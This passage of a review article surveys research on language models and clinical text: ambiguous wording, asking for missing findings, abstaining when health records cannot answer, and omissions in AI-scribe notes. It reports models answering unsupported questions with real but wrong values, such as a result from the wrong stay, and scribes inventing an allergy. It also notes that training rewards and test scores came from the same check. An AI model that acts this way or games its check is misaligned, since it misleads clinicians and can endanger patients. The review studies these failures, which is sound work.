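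Nguyen and colleagues name abbreviations and missing units as the main causes of error. They tested this by changing only those two features in the fixed sentences, so that "heart rate 80 bpm" became "HR 80". Setting their aggregation scores beside those for the full note style shows that the explanation fits small models better than strong ones:

| Model | Full names and units | Abbreviations, no units | Note style |
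|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 43.8 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.7 | 44.8 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 82.6 | 80.6 | 63.2 |

Abbreviations and missing units account for all of Gemma's loss, but for only about 3 of the 10 points GPT-4.1-mini lost and 2 of the 19 Qwen3-8B lost. The note-style text was also nearly three times as long as the fixed sentences, and a manual check found errors in 4 of 100 converted samples. If each sample was a single reading, a patient with ten readings would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one error (1 − 0.96^10), and a model could count correctly and still miss the expected answer. The drop in aggregation may therefore overstate how much realistic wording confuses strong models.

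Further training on medical text often made small models worse with numbers. MediPhi scored 22% on arithmetic with structured fields, compared with 76% for Phi-3.5-mini, the general model it was trained from. MedGemma scored 1.6% on comparison, compared with 63% for Gemma 3. This low score may partly reflect the answer format, because comparison is the only operation whose answer requires a date and time, and MedGemma found 97.5% of single values. But Huatuo-o1 and UltraMedical, whose medical training included worked reasoning, both beat their base model, Llama 3.1, on comparison and aggregation with structured fields. All of these medical models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

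### How patients word their messages

Patients vary their wording even more than clinicians do. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. The messages came from 61 artificial cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit health forum. Some rewrites made the patient sound unsure or dramatic. Others added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the capitalization, or swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or be given a test or other resource.

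The investigators subtracted the rate at which advice changed when a model received the same message again. The figures below are the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers cases in which the model switched to advising home care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more.

| Rewrite | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
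|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Overall accuracy on this advice did not change. Across most rewrites, the models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than they did men.

The tone results are the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B wrote the dramatic and unsure versions, and the investigators checked them by hand. But a patient who sounds unsure of a symptom has arguably given weaker evidence of it, so a doctor might also respond differently to these versions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives clinicians and models the same altered cases, so their responses can be compared. Extra spaces are a cleaner test because they cannot change what a patient means.

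In a second experiment with 1,333 examination and skin-disease cases, Gourabathina and colleagues found that every rewrite they tried cut diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Converting the text to lowercase lowered accuracy about as much as swapping the patient's gender. Because such different edits caused similar losses, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may not lose as much.

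Everyday vocabulary did far less harm in a test of factual knowledge. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) reworded multiple-choice health questions as a layperson might ask them and tested 13 models in 15 languages. No model's average accuracy changed by more than two points within any group of languages. These are net figures, so gains on some questions could offset losses on others. Stable answers were also easier to achieve in this task, because the listed options limit what a model can reply, while advice on whether to see a doctor often rests on a close judgement.

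The language of the question mattered much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80% of questions correctly in languages with plentiful training text, such as English, Spanish and Hindi; 61% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali; and 45% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. Most other models also became less accurate, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama scored highest, at 86%, in the last group. Ghosh and colleagues call that result unusually high and do not explain it.

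### Choosing a reading or asking

Asking a question takes time, so a model shouldn't ask about every expression with two readings. Suppose the likeliest reading has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting on the wrong reading does harm *H*, and the delay from asking does harm *C*. The model should ask when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. For "glucose 5.6" in a talkative patient, *p* is close to zero. If a patient writes "My blood sugar is 25", *p* may be near one half and *H* is very large, so the model should ask for the unit. Because both readings are emergencies, it should also tell the patient to get urgent help in the same reply.

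Sometimes any sensible reading of an ambiguous question will do. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026), which tested an assistant for people who wear glucose monitors, gives the example "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" An average, a warning about a sharp afternoon drop and a graph are all valid answers. The answer key allowed only one, so the assistant lost marks for reasonable replies. Giving the average and mentioning the drop would have been more useful than asking which the patient wanted.

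Reading more of the record may also resolve an ambiguity. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, for simpler questions, Claude Haiku 3.5 on filling in a heart-procedure registry from the records of 25 patients. Accuracy was 96% on questions about medications and events, the least ambiguous category, but 62% on the timing of events, where a triage note, a nursing record and a bill may each give a different time. The prompt told the models to decline when unsure, but they declined timing questions only 4.9% of the time. Two trained human abstractors agreed on about 98% of all answers before discussing them, which suggests that the records usually contained enough information to determine the answer. However, there were only four timing questions, and the study did not report human agreement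 on them separately. All four investigators work for or advise the company that ran the study.

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) presents EHR-ChatQA, a set of 366 tasks that focus on asking the user for clarification. A language model plays a hospital user who opens with a vague request, such as "Show me recent labs", without saying which tests or how recent. The model under test can question the user, search the database and search the web before it writes a database query. "How many emergency patients are there?" could mean patients whose admission was urgent or patients who came through the emergency room, and only the user knows which. But if the user asks about Lopressor and the database lists metoprolol tartrate, the model can find the match itself, because both names refer to the same drug.

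Each model tried every task five times. In 286 of the tasks, the user adds conditions step by step. In the other 80, the user changes course depending on what the model finds.

| Model | Step by step, at least one success | Step by step, all five | Changing course, at least one success | Changing course, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 57.7% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.3% | 47.6% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
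| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 35.3% | 53.8% | 11.2% |

The simulated user phrased things differently each time, while the tested models' settings minimized their own randomness. The gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding all five times is therefore largely due to the models' failure to handle changes in wording. In one example, a user who had asked about patients with diabetes then asked, "And what about their age, specifically over 65?" The model searched all patients instead of only those with diabetes, although it had handled "How many of those are over 65?" correctly. When o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash failed a task all five times, the most common cause, in 52% of cases, was missing a database term, such as the brand name Coumadin for warfarin.

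Longer conversations also failed more often, even within the same task. The extra questions may have contributed, since the model has to keep track of and apply every answer, but a model that is already making mistakes may also need more turns. EHR-ChatQA scores only the final result, and every conversation in it starts from a vague request. It therefore doesn't penalise a model for questioning every user, and it can't show whether a model recognises a request that is already clear enough to answer.

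## Missing findings and the value of asking for them

A model can usually clear up an unclear request by asking the user one question, but a missing finding can be harder to obtain. The user may not have it either, and somebody may need to search another system, call the laboratory or take blood. In simulated consultations, models that ask for missing findings can diagnose far more patients correctly than models that answer at once, though they still often ask for the wrong things or stop asking too early.

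### Four reasons for a gap

In the spironolactone example, the doctor needs a recent potassium result and the prompt contains none. The reason for the gap determines the next step:

| What happened | Where the result is | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody did the test | It doesn't exist | A blood test |
| Another clinic did the test, but nobody entered the result in this record | On paper or in the other clinic's system | The outside result, or a repeat test |
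| The laboratory is still analysing the sample | It will arrive later | The pending result, if the decision can wait |
| The result is in the record, but the software left it out of the prompt | In the record | A search of the record |

The prompt looks the same in all four cases, so a model given no result shouldn't conclude that nobody did the test. It can ask whether anyone has measured the potassium recently and, if so, what the result was. Symptoms can be missing from a note for similar reasons. If the note doesn't mention chest pain, the patient may have denied it, or the doctor may not have asked or may not have written down the answer.

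### The statistical classes of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Let *M* be the event that the value is missing, *O* everything the record contains, and *V* the value itself, known or not.

Data are missing completely at random when P(*M* | *O*, *V*) = P(*M*), meaning that neither the rest of the record nor the value itself affects the chance of a gap. For example, a blood test result may be missing because a technician dropped the tube, which was equally likely to happen to any other patient's sample.

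Data are called, rather misleadingly, missing at random when P(*M* | *O*, *V*) = P(*M* | *O*), meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on facts in the record. For example, a clinic may check potassium every year in patients who take a diuretic and seldom in anyone else. Among patients with the same drug list, those with high potassium and those with normal potassium are then equally likely to lack a result.

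Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap still depends on *V* after allowing for *O*. Heavy drinkers may leave a question about alcohol blank more often than other patients. A doctor may skip a potassium test because the patient looks well, without recording that impression, so the absence of a result is evidence about the patient.

The class of missingness determines how well the rest of the record can substitute for a missing result. When data are missing at random, results from patients with similar records give a fair estimate of the missing one. When data are missing not at random, that estimate is biased, and the size of the bias cannot be determined from the record alone. Even a fair estimate is little help with the spironolactone decision, because similar patients may have an average potassium of 4.3 mmol/L while this patient's is 5.6.

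Experimenters who delete a whole category of findings do so regardless of the values, so the deleted findings are missing completely at random, unlike most findings missing from hospital records. Doctors tend to order the tests they expect to matter, so deletion experiments probably remove decisive results more often than ordinary practice omits them.

### What removing findings costs

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, removed findings from 469 diagnostic cases: 170 from the NEJM Image Challenge, a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*; 170 from the examination questions in MedQA; and 129 from MediQ, an interactive test built largely from MedQA. A language model sorted the information in each case into six categories, and the researchers hid one category at a time. Llama-3.3-70B then had to name the diagnosis without asking any questions.

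Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory findings, 16.6 without imaging results, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. The model received the imaging results as written descriptions, not images.

These losses are larger than those in Koo's experiment, where deleting some of the laboratory values from discharge summaries barely changed the scores. Koo's models had up to five summaries per patient, and a summary's diagnosis list may still name the condition that a deleted value indicated. The writer of a short test case leaves out the diagnosis on purpose and includes only a few findings, so each one matters more.

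The tasks also differed. Koo's models only had to predict broad categories, and long-term conditions tend to reappear at the next visit, while Llama had to rank one specific disease first. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Early attempts at asking

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), an early test of letting models ask for missing information, found that doing so made their accuracy worse. The study turned exam questions into conversations. The model under test saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It could then choose an answer or question a simulated patient, which was another language model with access to the full case.

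Models that could ask for missing findings were 11.3% less accurate, in relative terms, than the same models when they had to answer at once. On the MedQA cases, GPT-3.5 scored 55.8% with the full case, 45.6% with only the opening facts, and 42.2% with the opening facts and the option to ask questions. The models asked nothing in most cases, and many of the questions they did ask were repeats or could not be answered from the case.

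GPT-3.5's questions did obtain useful facts, but the model failed to use them in dialogue form. When Li and colleagues removed the repeats from its conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, accuracy rose to 2.3 points above answering immediately.

In their best system, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale three times, explaining each rating, before deciding whether to ask a question or answer. GPT-3.5 then reached 50.2% accuracy, recovering slightly less than half of what it had lost when information was missing. The models are now obsolete, but later work reused the test. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask better clinical questions, changed only the component that writes the questions, so that the test would isolate their quality.

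### How MedClarify chooses a question

MedClarify gives a language model a method for deciding what to ask. At each turn, the model lists five candidate diagnoses and gives each a confidence score. It then writes several questions. Most are meant to weaken the leading diagnosis and support another candidate, and one is meant to find diseases that are not on the list. To score a question, the system has the model redo its list twice, once as if the patient had answered yes and once as if the answer were no.

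The largest part of the score is the information gain, the expected fall in entropy. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how widely the probability is spread across the diagnoses. It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

Suppose a patient with chest pain has a 0.5 probability of a heart attack, 0.3 of pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and 0.2 of a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. One could ask whether leaning forward eases the pain, as it typically does in pericarditis. Assume 80% of patients with pericarditis would say yes, compared with 10% of those with either other condition.

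| | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Pericarditis | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.49 | 0.97 | 1.21 |

Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities by multiplying each diagnosis's earlier probability by the chance of the answer if that diagnosis is correct, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. For "yes", the products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.02, so the probability of pericarditis becomes 0.24/0.31, or 0.77.

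MedClarify weights both answers equally, so it calculates the information gain as 1.49 − (0.97 + 1.21)/2 = 0.40 bits. But only 31% of these patients would say yes, and weighting each answer by its probability gives 0.35 bits.

That difference is small, but equal weighting can badly overrate a question that few patients would answer yes to. Suppose a tenth of patients with an embolism cough up blood and nobody with the other two conditions does. Only 2% of all patients would then say yes when asked about it, and the true expected gain is 0.05 bits. Equal weighting gives 0.75 bits, which ranks this question well above the more useful one about leaning forward.

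Two other terms adjust the score:

Score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × divergence + 0.15 × breadth

Divergence is 1 minus the average similarity between the diagnoses on the "yes" list and those on the "no" list, so it favours questions that separate whole families of disease. The similarity of two diagnoses depends on their chapters in ICD-11, the international classification of diseases, and a language model supplied the scores. For example, infections and immune disorders score 0.65, while infections and hormonal disorders score 0.20. All three diagnoses in the chest-pain example are in the chapter on circulatory diseases, so their divergence is zero, although a heart attack and pericarditis need very different treatment. Breadth favours questions that leave several possibilities open, which partly offsets the preference for low entropy.

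Once the patient answers, the system uses Bayes' rule to combine the new evidence with the earlier probabilities. Wong and colleagues added this step because a model that scores the diagnoses from scratch each time tends to focus on the same few details. A new diagnosis starts with the average probability of the existing ones. Questioning ends after ten turns, or sooner if the leading diagnosis has a probability above 0.97 or more than 0.85 higher than the next.

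Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the example, one in ten heart-attack patients would say that leaning forward helps. For them, entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.97 bits, but most of the probability moves to the wrong disease. In simulated consultations, Ling (2026, *From Hindsight to Foresight*) found that changes in entropy did not consistently track movement towards the right diagnosis. Entropy also doesn't account for harm, so ruling out a fatal clot can count for no more than ruling out a pulled muscle.

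### How much the questions helped

For the hardest test, Wong and colleagues hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main symptom. They compared MedClarify with a naive questioner, in which the same model asked whatever it thought would help to rule out its current diagnosis. The table shows how often the top-ranked diagnosis was right, in per cent:

| | NEJM | MediQ | MedQA | Average |
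|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full case, no questions | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 45.7 |
| Hidden findings, no questions | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Hidden findings, naive questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 37.8 |
| Hidden findings, MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 43.5 |

MedClarify averaged 26.9 points higher than the model that answered immediately. Asking naive questions accounts for 21.2 of those points, and the rest of MedClarify's method added the other 5.7, or about 27 more correct diagnoses among the 469 cases. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between five runs on the same cases, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients. With the newer GPT-5.1, MedClarify's advantage over naive questions on the MediQ cases was 2.3 points, or three patients out of 129.

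Naive questions helped much less when only one category of findings was missing. On NEJM cases without imaging results, they gained about 0.9 points over the single-shot answer, while MedClarify gained 23.7. Without laboratory findings, they gained 1.7 points and MedClarify gained 11.5. Almost any sensible question uncovers something new when nearly everything is hidden, but many concern facts the model already has when only one category is.

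It isn't clear which part of MedClarify makes it effective. Information gain without the divergence and breadth terms was less effective in testing, but that version also lacked the Bayesian update.

### The simulated patient

These gains depend on a simulated patient who has access to the whole case and answers each question with one clear fact. Real patients forget, contradict themselves and bring up things that nobody asked about, and Wong and colleagues accept that this difference may make their results too optimistic.

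The simulated patient can also give laboratory and scan results. In one published dialogue about a man with a painful rash, MedClarify sensibly asks first whether anyone has tested for cold agglutinins, antibodies that make red blood cells clump in the cold, and then asks for the result. In a clinic, the answer to the first question might well be no, and someone would then have to order the test and wait. In the simulation, a blood test takes no more time than a question about smoking. If the case doesn't mention a finding, the patient says there is no information, and the system discards the reply. The simulation therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes a result that doesn't exist from one that exists elsewhere.

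Some later evaluations separate talking to the patient from obtaining results. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) pair the simulated patient with a simulated reporter. They found that models with strong diagnostic reasoning did not necessarily collect information well. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), the model must use clinical tools to get test results, within a fixed limit on interactions.

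### Asking for the wrong things

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) also withheld some results until later. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds from the first appointment to long-term treatment. The models had to request information one item at a time, and 15.2% of their requests were for results that were not yet available.

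The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), though better models may be better at both asking and diagnosing. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where several requested just one or two items and so missed genetic results that affect the choice of treatment.

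Ling tested whether models misdiagnose because they lack medical knowledge or because they choose questions poorly. The main experiment used 181 cases that DeepSeek V3.2 could diagnose from the full text. When the model had to request facts one at a time, it diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly after three requests. Ling then showed it each full case, without the diagnosis, and had it pick out the most useful facts. With the top three, it diagnosed 73.5% correctly.

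Part of this gap arose because only 59% of requests produced a new fact. But when Ling limited the hindsight selection to as many facts as the model had obtained, accuracy was still 63.0%. Which facts the model had therefore mattered more than how many. Similarly, *ELICITED* (2026), which simulates triage interviews based on hospital records, found that interviews that uncovered different amounts of information left comparable uncertainty about how urgent the case was. Ling's 40-point gap is still an upper limit on what better questions could achieve, because doctors can't see a test's result before choosing the test.

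How well a model chooses what to ask may also matter less than it seems when every question is sure to get an answer. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) used 50 artificial cases, each at four levels of completeness. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 105 situations where Qwen 3.8 27B asked, they compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random from those still hidden.

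| | Fact chosen by the model | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The 5.7-point rise in correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance. The chosen facts may have made the model more likely to commit to a diagnosis, but they didn't make its diagnoses more reliable. Random choice was a strong baseline because every available fact came from the patient's own case, so no request could fail. Qwen was also poor at judging whether it had enough information, and asked for more in half of the cases that were already complete.

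### Stopping too soon

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested were also poor at judging when to stop, and some made the opposite error. The study presented 1,050 published case reports as sequences of findings, revealed one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or give a final diagnosis. Three other language models had marked the point at which the findings ruled out every alternative on a list of ten diagnoses.

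The small Qwen3-8B answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often, but they sometimes failed to answer even after the evidence was sufficient. Extra reasoning before each decision made early answers more common in all seven models tested with it. For Qwen3.8-27B, early answers rose from 37% to 94% of cases, and accuracy among the cases it answered fell from 73% to 37%.

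When Feng and colleagues held back the early answers until the marked point, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 points, depending on the model. This shows how much answering too early lowers accuracy, but a hospital could not use the same method, because nobody marks where the evidence becomes sufficient in a real patient's record.

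## Recognising that the record does not contain the answer

A model must detect that a finding is missing before it can ask for it. Often nothing draws attention to the gap, and the record contains a similar fact that looks like an answer. In tests from 2026, models that did well on answerable questions about hospital records often answered unanswerable ones too, and models that checked AI-written notes rarely detected omissions.

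### Why an absence is hard to notice

A model can find a fact by matching the words of a question to words in the record. If the fact is absent, there are no words to match, so the model has to identify what the record ought to contain, search everywhere the fact could be, and recognise that it isn't there.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version of this task. They gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. A short program could do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged an F1 of 71%. Added text was much easier to find. Three models found unrelated lines inserted into poems with an F1 of about 99.5%, but scored 74%, 33% and 30% on lines removed from poems.

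The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input, can only point to text that is there. Fu and colleagues tested this by putting a "missing line" marker at each gap, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%. This fits the explanation, but the markers also revealed the location and number of the gaps, which would help any reader.

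Those models are old, and none of the documents were medical, but a test with images suggests that the weakness has persisted. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine newer vision-language models on pictures edited so that an essential part was no longer visible. The models recognised this in 40% to 70% of the edited images, compared with 97.6% for people.

There is no complete version of a patient's record to check it against, so the meaning of a missing entry depends on how staff keep that part of the record. Nurses log every dose they give, so a log with no insulin entry for an afternoon is fairly good evidence that the patient received none. A blank allergy list is poor evidence that the patient has no allergies, because staff may not have asked. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning "completeness-sensitive".

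### What a justified abstention requires

Abstention means declining to answer because the available evidence doesn't support an answer. A model that replies "the record does not contain the answer" without searching the record may be right, but only by luck. To justify the reply, it has to search the right patient, hospital stay and period, and identify which of the question's requirements the record doesn't meet. A failed database query or an empty result from the wrong hospital stay doesn't show that the answer is missing. The model must also still answer questions that the record supports.

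Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-RobustGym*, test whether models recognise when a record cannot answer a question, using 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV. The questions in each pair have the same clinical purpose but differ in one necessary condition, so the record supports an answer to only one of them. The database stays the same, so "noise" here means a mismatch between question and record, not damaged data. The model writes database queries or Python code, sees the results, and can try again before it answers. If the record supports no answer, the model should reply NULL, the database term for an empty value.

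Let *D* be the database and *q* the question. The mismatch can arise at three levels:

- **Record level.** A patient, hospital stay or event that the question requires has no record: *D*[*u*] = ∅, where *u* is the thing the question refers to.
- **Value level.** The record exists, but the value *v* is empty or contradicts the value *v*<sub>q</sub> that the question assumes: *v* = NULL or *v* ≠ *v*<sub>q</sub>. If several records could be the relevant one, this must be true of all of them.
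- **Query level.** The records and values exist, but no combination of them meets the question's conditions. Let *C*<sub>q</sub>(*D*) be the set of possible combinations, and let *φ*<sub>q</sub>(*C*) equal 1 if combination *C* meets the conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The set is not empty, but *φ*<sub>q</sub>(*C*) = 0 for every *C* in it.

In one query-level question, a model is asked for the first insulin dose given after the patient's blood potassium first exceeded 6.0 mmol/L. The record shows 10 units of insulin at 09:00 and the first potassium result above 6.0 at 10:00. Both entries are present and complete, but the insulin came before the potassium result, so this combination fails the question's time condition (*φ*<sub>q</sub> = 0). No later dose is recorded, so the right answer is NULL. Doctors use insulin to lower dangerously high potassium, so answering "10 units" would make an apparently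 untreated patient look treated.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made similar mistakes at each level:

| Level | The question assumed | The record showed | GPT-5.4 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A second test of the heart's electrical system during one stay | One such test, listed second among four procedures | The date of that one test |
| Value | That staff gave the dose in the second insulin entry | A second entry marked as not given | 2 units, from the third entry |
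| Query | A diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in the first hospital stay | That diagnosis only in the second stay | A potassium result from the second stay |

Every answer was a real value from the right patient's record. In the atrial fibrillation case, GPT-5.4's explanation included the fact that the first stay lacked the diagnosis. A doctor who read the whole reply could have spotted the mismatch and might have found the reply more useful than NULL, but software that took only the answer would have stored a result from the wrong stay.

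### Why refusing everything does not score well

On a supported question, the model earns credit for matching the correct answer. On an unsupported one, it must reply NULL and its searches must have produced evidence of the unmet requirement; GPT-5.2 checks that evidence. A model that always refused would score zero on supported questions, and if it ran no searches, it would also score zero on unsupported ones.

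The table shows results for the 1,008 test pairs. The last two columns, calculated from the published breakdown by level, show how often each model abstained on unsupported questions and how often it had evidence when it abstained.

| Model | Success, supported | Success, unsupported | Abstained | Abstentions with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 62% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 37% | 99% |
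| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 64% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 29% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 46% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% | | |

GPT-4.1 abstained on 81% of unsupported questions, more than any other model, but only 35% of those abstentions were backed by evidence, so its success rate was 28.5%. It also scored only 37.7% on supported questions, often failing to find answers that were in the record. Kimi-K2.5 almost always had evidence when it abstained, but it answered most of the unsupported questions instead of abstaining. A test of supported questions alone would have rated Kimi and Gemini about equal.

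Query-level questions were the hardest for all seven models. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43% of them, compared with 58% at the record level and 66% at the value level. It failed 42% of unsupported questions even though its code ran without errors, about twice the share for supported questions, so failed code doesn't explain its difficulty with unsupported ones.

About a quarter of the unsupported questions test something slightly different, because they concern groups of one to four cases and the instructions forbid reporting a figure for groups that small. Hospitals withhold small counts in a similar way to protect privacy. GPT-5.4 succeeded on only 21.5% of these questions, compared with 72.1% of questions about groups with no matching cases. This rule doesn't account for the overall drop, because the seven models' average also fell on questions about individual patients, from 76.8% to 49.5%.

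Two reviewers checked the 344 pairs containing a question that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini had failed, and found substantive problems in 27. Qiao and colleagues corrected these and reran the affected tests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. The test covers only the database's tables, so it excludes facts that appear only in free-text notes.

### Succeeding every time

A model that recognises a gap once may miss it the next time. Qiao and colleagues gave eight models four attempts at every question. As in EHR-ChatQA, the two measures are how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) and how often all *k* do (pass^k). When a model has succeeded in *c* of its four attempts, pass^k for that question is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

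pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(4, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A question with three successes has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.5, and a pass^4 of zero.

Over four attempts at each question, supported or unsupported, GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of questions but all four times on only 44.5%. Gemini's figures were 83.9% and 58.3%. Most of the models succeeded all four times on fewer than half the questions. GPT-5.4's success rate on a single attempt was about 67%. If all questions were equally hard for it and the attempts were independent, it would succeed all four times on about 20% (0.67<sup>4</sup>). The actual figure is higher because the model handles some questions reliably and is erratic on others. A hospital can't use the 82.4% figure as a guide, since nobody would know which of the four answers to trust.

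### What instructions and training changed

The simplest remedy was to add one sentence to the prompt telling the model to check carefully for supporting evidence before answering. Average success rose from 37.9% to 40.1% on unsupported questions and from 62.2% to 64.0% on supported ones. On unsupported questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, about 6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each lost half a point.

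Training had a much larger effect on five smaller models. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned from 1,000 successful attempts by stronger models. In reinforcement learning, it then attempted other questions itself and received a reward for each success. PPO and GRPO are two methods of doing this. Each cell gives success on supported and then unsupported questions, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised, then PPO | Supervised, then GRPO |
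|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2 / 0.0 | 30.6 / 19.9 | 39.4 / 34.0 | 47.4 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 / 0.5 | 33.8 / 22.8 | 29.9 / 22.8 | 51.8 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1 / 5.9 | 42.4 / 34.7 | 70.4 / 62.6 | 67.9 / 54.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0 / 0.6 | 48.8 / 40.3 | 62.8 / 58.5 | 62.8 / 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 / 0.3 | 52.5 / 31.8 | 25.1 / 23.1 | 49.1 / 39.7 |

After PPO training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on unsupported questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without such training. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to use the database at all, since most of these models could answer almost nothing before training. PPO made Llama worse on both kinds of question, and GRPO lowered Qwen3-32B's score on unsupported questions while raising its score on answerable ones. Each result comes from a single training run. The same GPT-5.2 check determined both the training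 rewards and the test scores for abstentions, so the models may partly have learned what that check accepts.

The mix of training examples mattered a great deal. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples in three different mixes:

| Training examples | Success, supported | Success, unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported only | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Unsupported only | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

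A model trained only on unanswerable questions and tested only on them would get the best score of the three, even though it could no longer answer any question.

After supervised training and GRPO, Qwen3-14B also improved on all five external benchmarks of questions about health records. Its score rose from 35.4% to 51.2% on TREQS, but only from 6.8% to 9.0% on the harder EHR-Complex. None of these benchmarks pairs supported questions with unsupported ones in this way, so the gains show better use of databases but provide little evidence about abstention. Training lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, on a test of school mathematics from 78.9% to 33.7%.

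### What AI scribes leave out

The same difficulty arises when a model checks a note against the consultation it describes. If an AI scribe leaves out an allergy, the note may still read well, and a doctor or model using it later has no sign that anything is missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. Language models flagged possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, and a panel of models then rejected any it could defensibly reject. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented.

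Omissions made up 23.1% of the 618 surviving findings. The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medication. In one case, the patient had answered the question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. The scribes also failed to recognise when the audio lacked an answer. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's reply about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

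These rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 1,295 suspected errors, one model confirmed 9.3% when told to refute them if it could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 suspected errors that the model had confirmed, and another, working on a separate sample, upheld 12 of 12. They also accepted all 13 they saw that the model had rejected, so the strict count may be too low, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown.

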